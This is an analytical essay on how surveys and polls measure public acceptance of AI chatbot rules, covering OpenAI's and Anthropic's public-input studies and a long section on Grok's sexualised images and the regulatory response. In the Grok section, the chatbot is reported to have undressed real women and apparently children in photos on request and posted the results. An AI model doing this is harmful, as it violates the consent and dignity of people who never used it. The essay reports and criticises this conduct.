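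Pollsters can also make a flawed question more useful by repeating it. Biased wording distorts the measured level of support, but if the bias stays the same, a change over time can still be real. Opposition to new local data centres rose from 49% to 61% between Annenberg's two surveys, and it rose by about as much among people who answered both times as in the full sample. A protest organiser couldn't tell from the turnout at two marches whether opinion had changed, because the weather could also explain the difference.

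Most people favour more regulation under nearly every question wording. YouGov found that 75% wanted AI more regulated and 4% wanted it less regulated, while 68% told Annenberg that the government had done too little and 8% said too much. The result also holds for sponsors with different interests. Anthropic, which favours stronger oversight, paid for a poll in which 75% of Massachusetts voters backed a bill requiring developers to have safety frameworks, according to GBH's *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026). Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that even the prospect of losing ground to China didn't reverse the majority among 1,741 registered voters.

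Polls also consistently find, across different question wordings, that trust in AI companies is low and that far more people are concerned than excited about AI. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier surveys, mostly from North America and Europe, and found general support for regulation and "low to middling" trust in technology companies. They caution against applying these findings elsewhere, since people in China and India are often more optimistic. Wording most affects responses on whether AI's benefits outweigh its harms, whether Congress should override the states, and whether to support outright bans.

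The robust findings count against any claim that the public is content to leave AI to the companies, but they don't show which AI values people would choose instead. Two voters might both tell YouGov that AI should be much more regulated, one because chatbots refuse too many requests and lecture people about politics, and the other because they refuse too few and give dangerous advice to teenagers.

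## Surveys that show people the model's rules

To find out which rules people would choose for a chatbot, researchers have to show them the rules, or at least answers that follow or break them. OpenAI, Anthropic and a group at Duke University have each run surveys like this. These surveys come closer to asking about AI values than any national poll, but none shows that the public accepts a company's rules.

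### OpenAI's thousand participants

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each person saw 5 to 20 invented requests to a chatbot, which OpenAI had picked because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. For each request, they ranked four possible answers by their own preference and explained their choices, without reading the Model Spec.

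OpenAI then told a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, to rank the same answers by how well they fitted the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and admitting uncertainty. People and the model disagreed mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

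OpenAI concluded that participants "largely agree with the Spec", but the average agreement of 80% is hard to interpret. If OpenAI compared the answers two at a time, random guessing would produce 50% agreement. An average can also hide a dissatisfied minority. If three-quarters of participants agreed with the ranking 90% of the time and the rest agreed 50% of the time, the average would still be 80%, but the Spec would predict the preferences of a quarter of participants no better than chance.

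The ranking model may also have inflated the figure. OpenAI acknowledges that it had already trained the model on human preference data, so the model could have predicted people's preferences without the Spec. Researchers could check by having the model rank the answers again without the Spec. If agreement fell only from 80% to 76%, most of the agreement would have come from the model's training.

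### What OpenAI changed and what it declined

OpenAI says it adopted some of the changes that participants' answers suggested, postponed some and rejected others. These details come second-hand from OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by a company that sells AI services. One adopted change confirmed that ChatGPT may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician, as long as it doesn't manipulate people by exploiting their particular characteristics. The old wording already allowed "general persuasive political content", so this was more a clarification than a change of principle.

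Many participants also favoured political content tailored to particular people or groups, but OpenAI declined to allow it because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this fitted its intentions but needed more work on safeguards first.

There is a good argument for declining. Participants judged one answer at a time, and someone who likes a well-aimed campaign letter may not have considered what happens when a campaign orders ten million of them. OpenAI makes a similar point about erotica, which participants judged without having to weigh children's safety or emotional reliance on the chatbot. But the 80% agreement came from the same kind of quick judgement, so if participants' support for tailored political content doesn't show what they would think after reflection, their agreement with the rest of the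 Spec doesn't either.

OpenAI also did not go back to the participants to ask whether its final proposals reflected what they had meant. Researchers and AI models had inferred general rules from the participants' reactions to particular answers.

### Anthropic's public constitution and what followed

Anthropic had asked people about rules more directly in 2023. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, it invited about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the sample was meant to be roughly representative of American adults by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on proposed rules or added their own. Staff then used the votes to choose statements, grouped them and rewrote them as a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang,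 Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the process.

Anthropic put the overlap between the public's constitution and its own at roughly 50%. That figure compares the ideas in the two documents, so it doesn't mean that half of the participants accepted Anthropic's rules or that the public rejected half of them. A rule could be missing from the public's version because people voted it down or because nobody proposed it. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* also describes a model that the company trained on the public's version. That model showed less social bias than one trained on the standard principles, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

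OpenAI funded similar experiments through a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI. The problems were shifting opinions, biased selection of participants and difficulty combining views on polarising subjects. In February 2025, OpenAI said it had been running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, and that it wanted much broader public input. The collective alignment study came out that August.

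In June 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* concluded that attempts to democratise these decisions "do not seem to have been meaningfully adopted". OpenAI's changes to the Model Spec are a partial exception, though the known changes are small. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) describes such exercises as consultative, because participants give their views but have no power over the finished model. That lack of power weakens any claim that the public has authorised the rules. It matters less for measuring opinion, which an honest survey can do even if the company ignores the result.

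### Judging a list and judging its parts

In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues showed people two constitutions of ten principles each, both produced with help from AI models. One was inferred from people's choices between pairs of answers, and nearly all of it concerned style, such as being clear, detailed and polite. The other also drew on people's written reasons and general statements about how AI should behave. It included rules about style as well as principles such as avoiding false or harmful information and acting without bias.

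The researchers recruited 101 people through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and randomly split them into two groups. Fifty-one people compared the two whole constitutions. The other 50 each rated six individual principles, three from each list, without seeing the rest.

| | Broader list | Style list |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred for personal use (51 people) | 41 | 10 |
| Preferred for governing AI across the US (51 people, one tie) | 40 | 10 |
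| Average rating of single principles for personal use, out of 5 | 4.44 | 4.57 |
| Average rating of single principles for governing AI, out of 5 | 4.39 | 4.44 |

People who saw the whole lists preferred the broader one by about four to one, while people who saw single principles rated those from the two lists almost equally. This is probably because nobody objects to "provide helpful, relevant information", and a reader who sees only one principle can't notice what the style list leaves out. Factual accuracy was the most common reason people gave for choosing between the whole lists, but it ranked only tenth of the 20 principles when people rated them one at a time.

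The omissions affected the model's behaviour. Bell and colleagues trained the same small open model on each list and gave both versions 100 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour. The version trained on the style list made harmful or violent suggestions in 37% of its answers, compared with 11% for the version trained on the broader list. A developer could therefore get excellent ratings for every principle it publishes and still train a model that the raters would find alarming.

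The survey had 51 participants, so the figure of 80% who preferred the broader list for themselves could be off by about 11 percentage points through chance. The broader list's lead over the style list is too large for chance to explain, but people were choosing between two texts, so some who picked the broader list may have thought neither was good enough.

### Rules for me and rules for everyone

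Bell and colleagues asked people which constitution they preferred for themselves and which they preferred for the whole US population, because the answers can differ. A crime novelist may want an assistant that describes a murder in detail but not want every 12-year-old to have one. A devout woman may want her assistant to follow her religion's teaching on marriage but think it wrong to make other people's assistants follow it.

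The totals hardly changed between the two questions, but people's reasons did. Seven of the 51 mentioned fairness when choosing for themselves and 13 when choosing for the country. Mentions of safety rose from five to eight, and mentions of tone fell from nine to five. These numbers are small, but they fit the idea that people think more about others when a rule will apply to others.

The question about the country is the better test of acceptance because it covers more than personal taste. OpenAI's participants ranked answers by their own preference, so the 80% reflects what people like to receive. Anthropic invited people to pick rules for a chatbot, which came closer to asking what should apply to everyone.

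Neither of Bell's questions tests whether people accept the developer's authority to write the rules. To test that, the researchers would have needed to tell people who wrote the rules and ask whether that was acceptable.

### Five principles with 85% approval

Suppose a company publishes five principles and a survey finds that 85% of people approve of each one. The company might announce that 85% of the public supports its principles. If approving of one principle makes a person neither more nor less likely to approve of another, the share who approve of all five is:

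0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.44

So only about 44% approve of the whole set, and a majority objects to at least one principle. With ten principles, about 20% would approve of them all.

Approvals of different principles are rarely independent. If the same 15% of people dislike all five principles, the other 85% approve of everything. If a different 15% dislikes each principle, 75% of people dislike one of them and only 25% approve of all five. Each principle has 85% approval in both cases, so the company can't tell them apart without looking at each person's full set of answers.

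A user can object to one principle and still accept the constitution, just as people accept a country's laws as a whole while disliking some of them. A user may also approve of every principle in it but reject the whole because it leaves out privacy. A survey therefore has to ask about the whole text as well as its parts.

### When a principle meets a hard case

People can also agree on a principle and disagree about what it requires. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), by Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, compares this problem to judging. Lawmakers can't foresee every case, so several rulings often fit the existing rules, and a judge has to choose between them by weighing competing values. A model is in much the same position when it applies "be fair" to a request nobody anticipated.

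OpenAI's own data contain examples of criteria that are hard to satisfy together. Participants in the collective alignment study also rated criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 to 10, and could add their own. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) contains around 15,000 of these criteria, covering 986 requests. In one request, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. The criteria with positive average ratings included stating a clear moral objection to discrimination and keeping a neutral, non-judgemental tone. A chatbot can't easily do both, even though everyone involved might endorse "uphold fairness".

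Participants did not see the criteria others had added, so some criteria were popular with only one person. Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each request. Using 982 raters and 140 of the requests, they tested whether each version's scores predicted which new answers people would prefer. For both versions, raters preferred the higher-scoring answer in a little over 60% of individual comparisons. When the researchers averaged everyone's rankings first, the scores matched about 75% of comparisons.

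The gap between 60% and 75% shows how averaging can make agreement look stronger. If 60 people out of 100 prefer answer A to answer B, a model that picks A matches the group's average ranking perfectly but disagrees with 40 people. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) uses a different set of people's stated wishes to argue that training one model to suit everybody rests on "an illusion of consensus". Letting users choose some settings would help with matters of taste, but not with rules that protect other people.

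A model may also fail to follow a rule people have approved, as the tests by Ahmed and colleagues showed, so approval of the written rules doesn't extend to everything the model does.

### Who picks the questions and the people

A company that runs such a survey chooses the questions, so it could fill the questionnaire with honesty and helpfulness and leave out its policy on criticising its own products. OpenAI deliberately chose contested subjects, which counts in its favour, but its selection still affected the 80% figure. The figure would probably have been lower with more requests about sexual content and higher with more about admitting uncertainty. There is no natural mix of questions that would give the true level of agreement with a document.

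The participants were not a random sample of the public either. The main problem is who joined rather than how many people did, because a random sample of 1,000 is large enough for many national polls. OpenAI's participants had to read English, which excludes most of the world, and had opted in to a study about AI. Hitzig and colleagues say the data can't support strong claims about how people in general would respond.

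### A survey that would be strong evidence

In a better survey, an outside body would draw a random sample of adults, including people who don't use AI, and question them in their own languages. That body, not the developer, would choose the rules, taking some at random from the full specification and adding the ones critics object to most. As in other polls, it would need to test the wording and let people say they had no opinion.

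Each person would read a plain summary of the whole text, then see the current model's real answers to several hard requests, with the best arguments for and against each answer. They would say whether they wanted the rule for themselves, whether it was acceptable for everyone, and whether it was acceptable for this company to decide. Some would also see a rival developer's rules, to check whether people simply approve of any rules they are shown. Bell and colleagues add a step that OpenAI skipped, returning the final text to the people it is supposed to represent so they can discuss and ratify it.

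Suppose 85% of people approved of each rule, 70% found the whole text acceptable for everyone, and 40% thought the company should be the one to write it. The company would have good evidence that most people found its rules acceptable but not its authority to set them. It could make the result more credible by promising before the survey to either change any rule that a majority rejected or publish its reasons for keeping it.

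The survey would still measure what people think after seeing the rules. OpenAI could then say that people who have seen its rules tend to find them acceptable, but not that its users have accepted them, since most users would not have seen the rules.

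## Grok's sexualised images and the claims of non-users

Usage figures, cancellations and ratings come only from users, but polls can also include people who don't use AI. In the winter of 2025–26, six months after Grok had praised Hitler, users of the social network X asked it to undress women and children in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. This harmed people who may never have used Grok.

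### What Grok did on request

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that a new feature let users alter pictures on X. According to The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), users flooded Grok's account from late December with requests to undress real people, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. Each request required only a photo and a few words.

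Whether a chatbot complies with such a request is a matter of AI values. In early January, Grok's account blamed the images on "lapses in safeguards". Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argues instead that the company chose to remove its guardrails or never to build them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, an estimated 83.5 million people were using Grok each month.

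There are two main estimates of how many sexualised images Grok made. The New York Times counted more than 4.4 million images in nine days and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 9 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Of these, 12,995 were sexualised, and 101 of those probably showed children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaled up, that is about 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 of children.

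Because the figure for children comes from only 101 images, sampling error alone means the true number could be from about 19,000 to 28,000. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* points out that CCDH also used AI to help classify the images and did not assess whether the people in them had consented. The 3 million is therefore a count of images, not victims. One woman could appear in hundreds of them, and some users may have edited pictures of themselves.

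Most of the people in the pictures were women, and few were famous. AI Forensics, a research group, studied images from posts mentioning Grok in the last week of December. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire". Of these people, 81% appeared to be women, 2% looked 18 or younger, and 6% were public figures. Futurism describes a trend for putting women in swastika bikinis. The targets included a Jewish Holocaust survivor.

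A man who used Grok to undress a colleague in a photo counted as an active user in its usage figures, and each new picture added to his recorded activity. The colleague didn't appear in those figures. She might not have known that the picture existed, she had no subscription to cancel, and leaving X would not have stopped him from uploading her photo.

Suppose 1,000 people use an image tool and 950 of them approve of its rules. The users make pictures of 400 non-users, all of whom object. The company can truthfully report 95% approval among users, but only 68% of the 1,400 people involved approve. If the users make pictures of 3,000 non-users who all object, approval among everyone involved falls to 24%, while the company's figure is still 95%.

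### The restrictions and the EU ban

By 6 January, governments around the world were objecting, as Chan (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, reported. Ofcom, the British media regulator, had contacted X the day before, and it opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Futurism, Engadget, *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* and an October update from Ofcom describe the restrictions that followed:

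| 2026 | Restriction | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | X limited image editing to paying users | Subscribers could still undress people, and Grok's website still did it for free |
| 14 January | X stopped Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothes, in every country | The separate Grok app reportedly still did it |
| January | X blocked new images of real people in bikinis wherever such images were illegal | Users in other countries could still make them |
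| By October | Grok's developer stopped people with UK internet addresses from making or viewing pornographic images in the separate app | The restriction did not cover users elsewhere |

The first restriction shows that the company was considering its users' interests rather than those of non-users. Users now had to pay, but the change did not help a woman whose harasser had a subscription.

Ofcom (2026) called X's later measures "a welcome development" but kept its investigation open. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images even when users told it the subject had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. In October, Ofcom had still not decided whether X had broken the law. It could not investigate how people made illegal images in the separate Grok app because the UK's Online Safety Act doesn't fully cover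 chatbots. The company did restrict the app after talks with Ofcom.

The European Commission was also investigating and had not finished by early December. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, X must assess the risks its services create. Vergnolle found that X had not mentioned Grok as a risk in any of its three annual reports, and that it had rated the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item".

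An EU ban on AI systems that make such images took effect on 2 December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, writes that the ban covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, made without their explicit consent. A separate clause bans systems that make child sexual abuse material. General-purpose chatbots remain legal if they have adequate safeguards, such as ways of detecting abuse, according to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* adds that individuals can complain to the authorities or go to court.

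The ban depends on the consent of the person in the picture, whether or not that person has used the system. But its wording may not cover much of what happened in January. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* lists a fake picture of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini among the images that caused the outrage. A bikini covers the intimate parts, so it is unclear whether the ban would apply to that picture. The Commission is taking comments until January 2027 on its draft guidelines for applying the ban.

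### Who should have a say

The women in these pictures seem to have had a right to some say in Grok's rules. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, and the decision to allow image editing affected the people in the photographs more than anyone else. The old Roman-law maxim that what touches all should be approved by all expresses a similar idea.

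The political philosopher Robert Goodin showed how far the principle of giving affected people a say extends in his 2007 article *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*. Suppose the principle covers only the people a decision actually affects. If xAI had decided in December that Grok must never undress real people in images, the women at risk would not have been affected and so would have had no claim to a say. They had a claim only because xAI allowed such images. A company can't use this test, because it would have to make the decision before it knew whom to consult.

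The principle must therefore include everyone the decision might affect. But who might be affected depends on which options are under discussion, and whoever sets the agenda could have chosen others. Goodin concludes that following the principle consistently would give nearly everyone in the world a say in nearly every decision.

Giving a vote to everyone who might be affected is easier to defend for Grok than for a chatbot that a firm uses to screen applicants for one bookkeeping job. A stranger could use Grok to make a sexualised image of anyone whose photo is online. The screening chatbot's rules could also affect many people, including the applicants, their families, people who might have applied and the firm's competitors, but hardly anyone thinks they should all vote on those rules. Goodin recognises the practical problem. If a smaller group has to decide, he suggests limiting its power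 over outsiders or having it compensate those it harms. On that view, xAI could let Grok's users decide how rude it should be to them, but not what it may do with other people's photos.

Robert Nozick, the American libertarian philosopher, had the more basic objection that being affected by a decision, even deeply, doesn't always give a person a right to take part in it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice will greatly affect all four, but it is her life, and nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries.

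This objection supports the claims of the people Grok undressed in images. The woman in the photograph is like the woman choosing a husband, and the user who wants the picture is like a suitor. He may be disappointed if Grok refuses, but that gives him no say over her body. She has a right to refuse regardless of what everyone else prefers, so she doesn't need a vote on Grok's rules. The EU ban gives her something close to that right.

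Employers could also cite Nozick by comparing the applicants they reject to rejected suitors. The comparison is weaker here because a woman may turn down a suitor for any reason, while many countries forbid employers to turn down an applicant because of her race. An applicant has no right to the job, but she can reasonably claim a right to a fair process, which might include knowing that a chatbot read her application and being able to ask a person to check its decision.

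### Being subject to a rule

Some philosophers prefer to give a say only to people who are subject to a decision's rules or coercion. This all-subjected principle explains why Canadians don't vote in American elections. The results affect them, but they live under Canadian law. The principle also avoids most of Goodin's expansion of who gets a say, because far fewer people are subject to a decision than might be affected by it.

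However, the principle gives the wrong result for Grok when it is applied to a company. Users are subject to xAI's rules because they agreed to its terms and Grok can refuse their requests. The woman in the photograph isn't subject to those rules, since xAI doesn't require anything of her. The principle would therefore give a say to the man who wants Grok to undress her in it, but not to her.

A defender could reply that the principle is about governments. The woman is subject to her country's laws, including any that let companies offer such a tool, so she should have a say in them. This reply is reasonable, but it makes her protection depend on how well her government can control the company.

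The job applicant is somewhere in between. The chatbot can't order her to do anything, but she has to answer its questions in a form it accepts if she wants the job. She can withdraw if she has several offers, but if every large employer in her town uses the same system, she is subject to its rules much as she is subject to a licensing office's.

### Giving more say to those with more at stake

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey propose a compromise in which people's power over a decision is proportional to their stake in it. Nearly everyone could then have some say, as Goodin's argument requires, but those with almost nothing at stake would have almost no power.

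Suppose 1,000 users would each gain one point if Grok edited photos without limits, and 20 women would each lose 100 points. The users win by 1,000 to 20 if everyone has one vote, but the women win by 2,000 to 1,000 if votes are proportional to stakes. When people vote for their own interests, weighting votes by stakes always selects the option with the larger total benefit, because the vote totals match the total gains and losses.

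But suppose Grok becomes more popular and has 3,000 such users. They win by 3,000 to 2,000, although the harm to each woman is the same. Weighting votes by stakes protects a minority only until enough people want something at its expense, whereas Nozick's right to refuse doesn't depend on the number of users. A defender of the proposal could answer that a wish to undress someone without her consent shouldn't count as a stake. That is plausible, but it means deciding what she has a right to refuse before counting any votes.

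The proposal works better in the job applicant's case, where nobody has such a clear right to refuse. Suppose an employer wants its chatbot to reject anyone who has been out of work for more than a year. The rule saves the firm time worth 50 points, and 30 of the 300 applicants lose two points each. The rule loses the weighted vote 60 to 50. But the other 270 applicants now have less competition, and if that is worth a tenth of a point to each, the rule passes 77 to 60.

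Small changes in the estimates can therefore decide the outcome, and everyone has a reason to exaggerate. For a screening chatbot, it may be more practical to give people stronger safeguards when they have more at stake. An applicant rejected for a Saturday job might get a short explanation, while someone who could lose her career might get a hearing before a person.

### Why people are not users

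Non-users differ from one another as much as users do. Some refuse to use AI, others can't use it or don't know how, and others are affected by someone else's use. A person can belong to more than one group. For example, a retired teacher who refuses to use chatbots may still find that a former pupil has used one to put her face on a naked body.

A company can't treat all non-use as evidence of the same thing, because people have different reasons for not using AI. In *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults between May and August 2025 and found that 373 had not used an AI chatbot in the past year. Of these non-users, 151 (40.5%) did not know that chatbots existed or could not use them. The other 222 (59.5%) deliberately avoided chatbots because they preferred not to use them or saw no use for them.

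Of the people who lacked knowledge or skills, 70.2% said that help with understanding and using chatbots might lead them to start. Deliberate non-users were more likely to have no interest at all in future use, at 31.9% compared with 12.6%. Across both groups, about 90 of the 373 non-users, or one in four, had no interest in ever using a chatbot. Counting all non-users as opponents of AI would be wrong for most of them, as would counting them all as future customers.

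Even deliberate non-use is weak evidence about AI values, because someone who sees no need for a chatbot hasn't judged what it refuses to do. But both groups of non-users also wanted guarantees of privacy and reliability, so some may have stayed away because they distrusted the companies.

The percentages would probably differ in the Italian population as a whole. People chose to take the survey, which spread online and through newspapers, and only 31% of respondents lacked a degree, compared with 85% of Italians. Savoldi and colleagues think this led them to underestimate skill gaps, so more than 40.5% of Italy's non-users may face such barriers. But people who dislike AI may have been less willing to answer questions about it.

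The survey classified people by their own reasons for not using chatbots, so it can't show how many had been affected by someone else's use. The people most exposed to that harm may also be underrepresented among users. Women made up 63.5% of the non-users but only 45.7% of the users, and AI Forensics found that most of the people in Grok's revealing pictures were women. The two studies cover different people and products, so the comparison is only suggestive.

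Researchers could measure what users' opinions leave out by asking a random half of adults whether their own assistant should edit photos of other people, and the other half whether other people's assistants should edit photos of them. If 60% of the first group and 15% of the second said yes, the difference would show how much people's answers depend on whether they imagine themselves as the user or as the person in the photo.

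### Whether governments already represent non-users

A developer could reply that non-users are already represented by elected governments, which are supposed to look after everyone. Governments did act in this case. X restricted image editing two days after Ofcom opened its investigation, though public anger may also have influenced the decision, and the EU's ban took effect within a year. Customers who quit Grok could not have given the women in the photographs a legal right to refuse.

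A ban passed by an elected parliament is also better evidence of what non-users think than the number of people using the product. The absence of a ban is much weaker evidence, because legislators may not have considered the problem or may have had other priorities, and because children can't vote.

The law was also slow to help victims. According to *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), EU rules before the ban applied only after the harm was done, relied on victims to find and report the images, and put the strictest duties on the largest platforms, although most of the harm was on small sites. The researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 linked to deepfake pornography, including 46 women, or about one in six of the female members. Only eight members had manipulated images still online, and many of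 the other cases were pages offering tools to make such images or records of removed sites. A schoolgirl without a legislator's staff and lawyers would find it much harder to get a picture removed.

The ban also depends on enforcement. UA.News, citing Politico, reports that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban began. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the AI Act, and appointments in 11 other countries were temporary.

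Borders are a deeper problem, because a government's power usually depends on where a company does business or where a user is, while a photo can come from anywhere. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, but *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports the regulator's explanation that the Online Safety Act is about protecting people in the UK. X's block on bikini pictures applied only where they were illegal. If a woman lives in a country that bans such pictures and a man making them of her lives in one that doesn't, her country's law may keep the pictures off screens there without stopping him from making them or showing them to his friends.

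Governments can also affect the protection of people who don't vote for them. Vergnolle describes intense pressure from the US administration on European regulators to enforce the Digital Services Act less strictly. A Spanish woman can vote in Spanish and EU elections, but not in the US elections that decide who applies this pressure.

The reply is stronger in the job applicant's case. She usually lives under the same laws as the employer, and a court that finds discrimination can order the firm to change its system or compensate her. But the firm may have bought its chatbot from a developer abroad, and a rule that marks applicants down for an informal writing style may be legal. Her government can require employers to explain such a rule or let her challenge it. Until it does, the developer and the employer can decide how the chatbot judges her without consulting her.
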